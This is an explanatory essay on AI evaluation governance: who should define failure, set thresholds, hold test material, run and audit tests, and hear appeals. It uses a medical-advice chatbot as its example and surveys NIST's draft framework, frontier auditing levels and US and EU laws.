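*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic way to choose. It announces nine criteria but lists eight under separate headings, four about the risk and four about the method. Its worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is, which may be the ninth criterion. The last column of the table applies the eight listed criteria to a chatbot that gives medical advice.

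| Criterion | What to ask | Medical-advice chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Who understands the harm? | Clinicians and patients |
| Sensitive information | Does the work need secrets? | Patients' records, but nothing classified |
| Urgency | Could people come to harm before a good test exists? | Yes, which favours whoever can start soonest |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Who wants the test to find it? | Patients more than vendors |
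| Access to the model | How much of its inner workings must the developer see? | Ordinary conversations are enough for most tests |
| Cost | Who can pay? | High, because clinicians must write and grade the cases |
| Expertise in the method | Who can build a sound test? | Evaluators and vendors |
| Verifiability and documentation | Could a public body tell if the test didn't work? | Largely, by asking other clinicians to regrade answers |

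The first step in choosing who controls an evaluation suite is to rule out anyone who lacks the skills, money, clearance or access to do the work. The second is to ask which remaining candidates would be quickest and which are independent enough, given how serious the risk is. If a capable candidate has the wrong incentives, the next question is whether a public body would notice a bad test, and how soon.

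In their examples, Thurnherr and colleagues propose that government institutes develop tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. If the worry is only that a model could help with unclassified information, they propose that public bodies fund several outside groups to develop the tests, and perhaps require AI companies to develop some that others can verify. They propose the same for tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks.

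The criteria often conflict, and Thurnherr and colleagues don't say how to weigh them. A vendor might develop a test for a medical AI fastest but have the worst incentives. Their question about verification suggests a useful rule that a party with a conflict of interest should do only work that somebody else can check. A vendor could write the software that runs the test, because an outsider can see whether it works. But the vendor shouldn't decide how many missed heart attacks are acceptable, because no later check can show that its choice was wrong.

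### NIST's method for building your own test

A user that wants its own suite can follow a method that NIST published in draft in August 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes its name from "test, evaluation, verification and validation". Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages. A hospital choosing a medical chatbot might go through them as follows:

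1. Articulate and organise. The hospital writes down what it needs to know, such as whether the chatbot sends people with heart attacks to the emergency department without also sending everyone with indigestion.
2. Define and construct. It decides what to measure and how. In NIST's terms, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the things the hospital wants to measure. An Event might be a set of simulated conversations, and a Block might cover missed emergencies.
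3. Apply and measure. The hospital runs the test and collects the data.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. It works out what the results mean for its decision, including what the test left out.

NIST's draft AI evaluation framework contains no list of tests that every system must pass. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". The draft also warns that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target (Goodhart's law). Marks, a risk consultant, fears that organisations will turn the framework itself into a box-ticking exercise.

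This method gives a user nearly all the ownership powers, which suits a large hospital with unusual patients, but a village clinic couldn't afford it. If 500 hospitals built 500 suites, their results would be hard to compare, and none would have enough cases to measure how often a rare but deadly mistake occurs. The method works better as a second stage, after a shared suite has been used to screen out the dangerous products. NIST closed the comment period on 6 October, so the final version may differ.

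### Auditing the vendor's own tests

An outsider can check a vendor's tests without owning them. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of leading AI companies' safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. The auditor also judges the company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

Suppose a vendor reports that its chatbot missed no emergencies in 2,000 conversations. An auditor could check the vendor's records to see whether it had run the test more than once, dropped unfavorable cases or used a different model from the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their own measures if the vendor's are poor. The vendor could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. The auditor would state the conditions under which each finding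 holds, and the finding would lapse when they no longer did, for example after a major change to the model.

They propose four assurance levels so that readers know how much an audit can prove. At AAL-1, the lowest, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. They describe this as the best of current practice. AAL-2 requires more access and looks at the whole company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

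Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may gain from more auditing. A more serious limitation is that a company can truthfully report passing a weak test. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, therefore proposes that outsiders examine the models with their own tools, and compares this to an independent crash test. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors both check a company's tests and run their own, and they accept that auditing needs meaningful standards. An audit is a good check on how a vendor runs a test, but somebody else still has to define failure.

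### Two objections to testing regimes

Abdu and Jacobs object to companies describing their own tests as standards, citing OpenAI's claim to be "creating industry-wide standards to protect children". A technical standard has authority partly because experts and affected groups argue over it until they reach some agreement. A company that writes a test alone and calls it a standard claims that authority without going through this process. Writing a test can also make a company look like an expert in child safety or elections, when its expertise is in AI.

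Abdu and Jacobs think the comparison can also delay regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing was much less developed than testing for cars and aeroplanes, and asked for money to improve it. They read this as an argument for research before regulation. Even if Amodei was right about the state of testing, that wouldn't make delay a good idea.

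They think a more formal procedure for company tests wouldn't solve the problem, because powerful companies can dominate standards bodies too. They want meaningful standards to come before evaluations, with a say for experts in the harm and for the people affected. Much of this is feasible. A vendor's suite can be labeled a company test, and a representative group can define failure before anyone writes the questions. Waiting for a full international standard would be harder to justify, since people are already asking chatbots about their symptoms. The slower, more representative process can define failure while evaluators update the questions.

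Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) object to testing regimes altogether. They argue that evaluators assume a company may release a model unless somebody shows it to be dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public, whereas drug companies have to prove that their products are safe. The campaigners also think that testing draws money and attention away from passing laws, and that without such laws a finding of danger may change nothing.

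A test can serve either rule, though. The burden of proof depends on what happens when the evidence is thin, and that depends on the threshold. Suppose a chatbot makes no dangerous mistakes in *n* separate emergency cases. The highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 clean cases, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. If the public has to prove danger, the chatbot goes on sale, because nobody has found any. If the vendor has to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it can't sell the chatbot until it has passed about 3,000 cases without a mistake. An untested chatbot would be legal under the first rule and banned under the second.

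Medical advice is an easier case, because evaluators can write thousands of realistic emergencies and count the mistakes. The objection is stronger for risks that nobody can sample in this way, such as a future model escaping human control. A clean result may be weak evidence of safety there, and a regulator might reasonably refuse permission even though no test has failed.

### What the law assigns to whom

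American state laws mostly let developers define failure in detail. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework, but they set its thresholds, run their own tests and decide whether to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

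Illinois's SB 315 goes further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and defends transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That pace of change is a fair reason not to write test questions into a statute, but a legislature could still say who should write them.

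The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for serious risks themselves. But the European Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it. Since August 2026 it has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

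*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have the government set the safety standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, and FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

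| Law or bill | Who defines failure | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Legislature in outline, developer in detail | Developer, if it uses one |
| New York RAISE Act | Mostly the developer, in its framework | Developer, if it uses one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly the developer, in its framework | Probably the developer, but audits become compulsory in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | EU law in outline, developer in detail | Developer, though the Commission can test or appoint experts |
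| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government | Government |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | New federal regulator | Possibly the developer, from independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No binding federal standard | Possibly the developer, from independent organisations |

The last two entries are uncertain because independent verification can work in several ways. Fathom describes a competitive market of licensed verifiers. Developers would presumably choose among them. According to Fathom, Anthropic proposed in June that a government unit set the safety outcomes and that the system prevent companies from shopping for lenient evaluators. OpenAI would instead have the same unit set only the audit method and let developers hire their own auditors.

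Under the White House pact, AI companies may choose their safety auditors before anybody has decided what counts as failure. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the pact as non-binding. Its "key areas" for monitoring still have no full definition, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

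By contrast, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

Even a strict law against catastrophes might do little about harmful medical advice. A chatbot that told one person after another to ignore chest pain could kill more than 50 people without causing a catastrophic incident as California defines it. Medical advice would need a separate arrangement.

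### Allocating the six powers for a medical chatbot

Suppose several companies sell chatbots that tell people at home whether their symptoms need treatment. Hospitals and insurers buy the chatbots, patients rely on them, and a health regulator can take them off the market. These parties want one shared evaluation suite.

A panel of patients, clinicians, hospitals, and ambulance and emergency staff, who have to deal with the chatbot's false alarms without having chosen it, should define failure. The panel could use survey rounds, as researchers do when they draw up core outcome sets for clinical trials, and might agree on four kinds of failure: missing an emergency, recommending something harmful, sending a healthy person to hospital, and refusing a question that the chatbot could have answered safely. Vendors should give evidence because they know which errors are hard to reduce together.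 They shouldn't vote, because the relative weight of two errors can decide which product wins, as it did with the two AI models in the medical questions example. Patient groups that take money from vendors would have to declare it.

The regulator should set the threshold, because it can enforce a limit and has to answer for it in public. It might allow at most one missed emergency in 1,000 and require the vendor to show this with 95% confidence. The suite must then have enough cases to be fair to vendors, because even a good chatbot that misses only 1 emergency in 10,000 could fail if the suite is too small.

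| Rule | Chance that a chatbot missing 1 in 1,000 passes | Chance that a chatbot missing 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| No misses in 3,000 cases | 5% | 74% |
| At most 2 misses in 6,300 cases | 5% | 97% |

The two rules protect patients equally well from a chatbot at the limit, but the longer test is much less likely to fail a good product by bad luck. Vendors could reasonably pay for the extra cases. The cases have to differ in more than wording, because a chatbot that misses one emergency will probably miss a reworded copy of it too. For needless hospital visits and refusals, the regulator could publish the rates and let each buyer set its own limit. A rural hospital two hours from its patients may tolerate fewer false alarms than one in a city.

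An independent laboratory should hold the test material. Hospitals would supply real cases, and clinicians would change the details so that nobody could recognise a patient. Vendors would see the format and some samples. Their contracts should forbid them from keeping the questions their computers receive during the test. An auditor with access to company records could check that vendors had deleted these questions and had submitted the models they sell.

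The regulator should randomly assign an accredited evaluator to run the test, so that vendors can't choose a lenient one. Clinicians would grade the answers without knowing which chatbot had given them. Two would grade each potentially dangerous answer, and a third would settle any disagreement. The regulator should also negotiate access to the models, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggest public bodies could do, so that evaluators don't have to ask the companies they are judging for it. Vendors would still test their own models before release, and a hospital could use NIST's method to try out the winning chatbot on its own patients.

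The evaluator should publish the results on a date fixed in advance. The vendor would have ten working days beforehand to point out factual errors, but couldn't delay the report or rewrite its conclusions. The report should give figures for each kind of failure separately, and break them down by patients' age, sex and language if there are enough cases.

The panel should revise the test, with the regulator's consent if a change would affect the pass mark. The laboratory should advise but not decide, because it would earn money from every new version. Hospitals would send the panel cases in which a chatbot had given bad advice, so that the panel could see what the test was missing.

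### Appeals and minority scores

Vendors, hospitals and patient groups should all be able to appeal. A patient group needs to be able to challenge a pass just as a vendor can challenge a fail. The route would depend on the complaint:

- If a case has a wrong or ambiguous answer, two outside clinicians review it within 30 days. If they agree that it is faulty, the laboratory removes it from every chatbot's score.
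- If the evaluator made a mistake in running the test, a different evaluator repeats the affected part.
- If the definition of failure is wrong, the panel considers it, but any change applies only from the next version.

The result would stand during an appeal, with a note beside it. A vendor will challenge only the cases its chatbot failed, so removing the faulty ones can only raise its score. For every case the vendor challenges, the reviewers should therefore also check a randomly chosen case that the chatbot passed, and remove it if it is faulty.

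Some disagreements will remain after everyone is heard. Suppose most of the panel accepts a chatbot naming a likely diagnosis without advising an examination, but the doctors count this as a failure. In 1,000 routine conversations, one chatbot does this 70 times and makes 20 other errors. Its failure rate is 2% by the majority's definition and 9% by the doctors'. The evaluator could publish both rates, with the second marked as a minority score. This takes little extra work because both come from the same answers, and a hospital that agrees with the doctors can use their rate.

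Minority scores need limits, or the report will include a score that suits each party. Each one might need the support of a quarter of the panel, who would have to define it before the test. Only the main score would determine whether a system passes. Any advertisement that quotes a minority score should also have to give the main one, because vendors would otherwise advertise whichever score made their system look best.

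### Signs that the arrangement is failing

The most serious warning sign would be test scores that improve while results for patients do not. Hospitals could ask people arriving with emergencies whether a chatbot had told them to wait. The number of such cases will rise as more people use chatbots, so vendors would have to report how many conversations their products handle to allow a comparison per million conversations. If chatbots miss half as many emergencies in the test as they did two years earlier, but just as many per million conversations in use, the test no longer measures the right thing.

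Assigning chatbots to evaluators at random makes lenient evaluators easier to spot. If one evaluator passes 18 of 20 chatbots and the others together pass 30 of 60, the difference is unlikely to be luck, and the regulator should have another evaluator repeat some of the first one's tests.

Other signs come from how the parties behave. Vendors may win most of their appeals while patients win none, or the patients on the panel may lose every vote and stop coming. Reports may start to appear late, especially the critical ones. Panel members may leave to work for vendors. Hospitals may stop mentioning the score when they choose a chatbot, which could mean they no longer find it useful. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, and one bad year wouldn't prove much.

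The regulator should publish these figures every year, but it shouldn't judge them alone. It sets the threshold and assigns the evaluators, so its own decisions may contribute to any problems the figures reveal. A national audit office could review the arrangement every few years and recommend moving a power to someone else.
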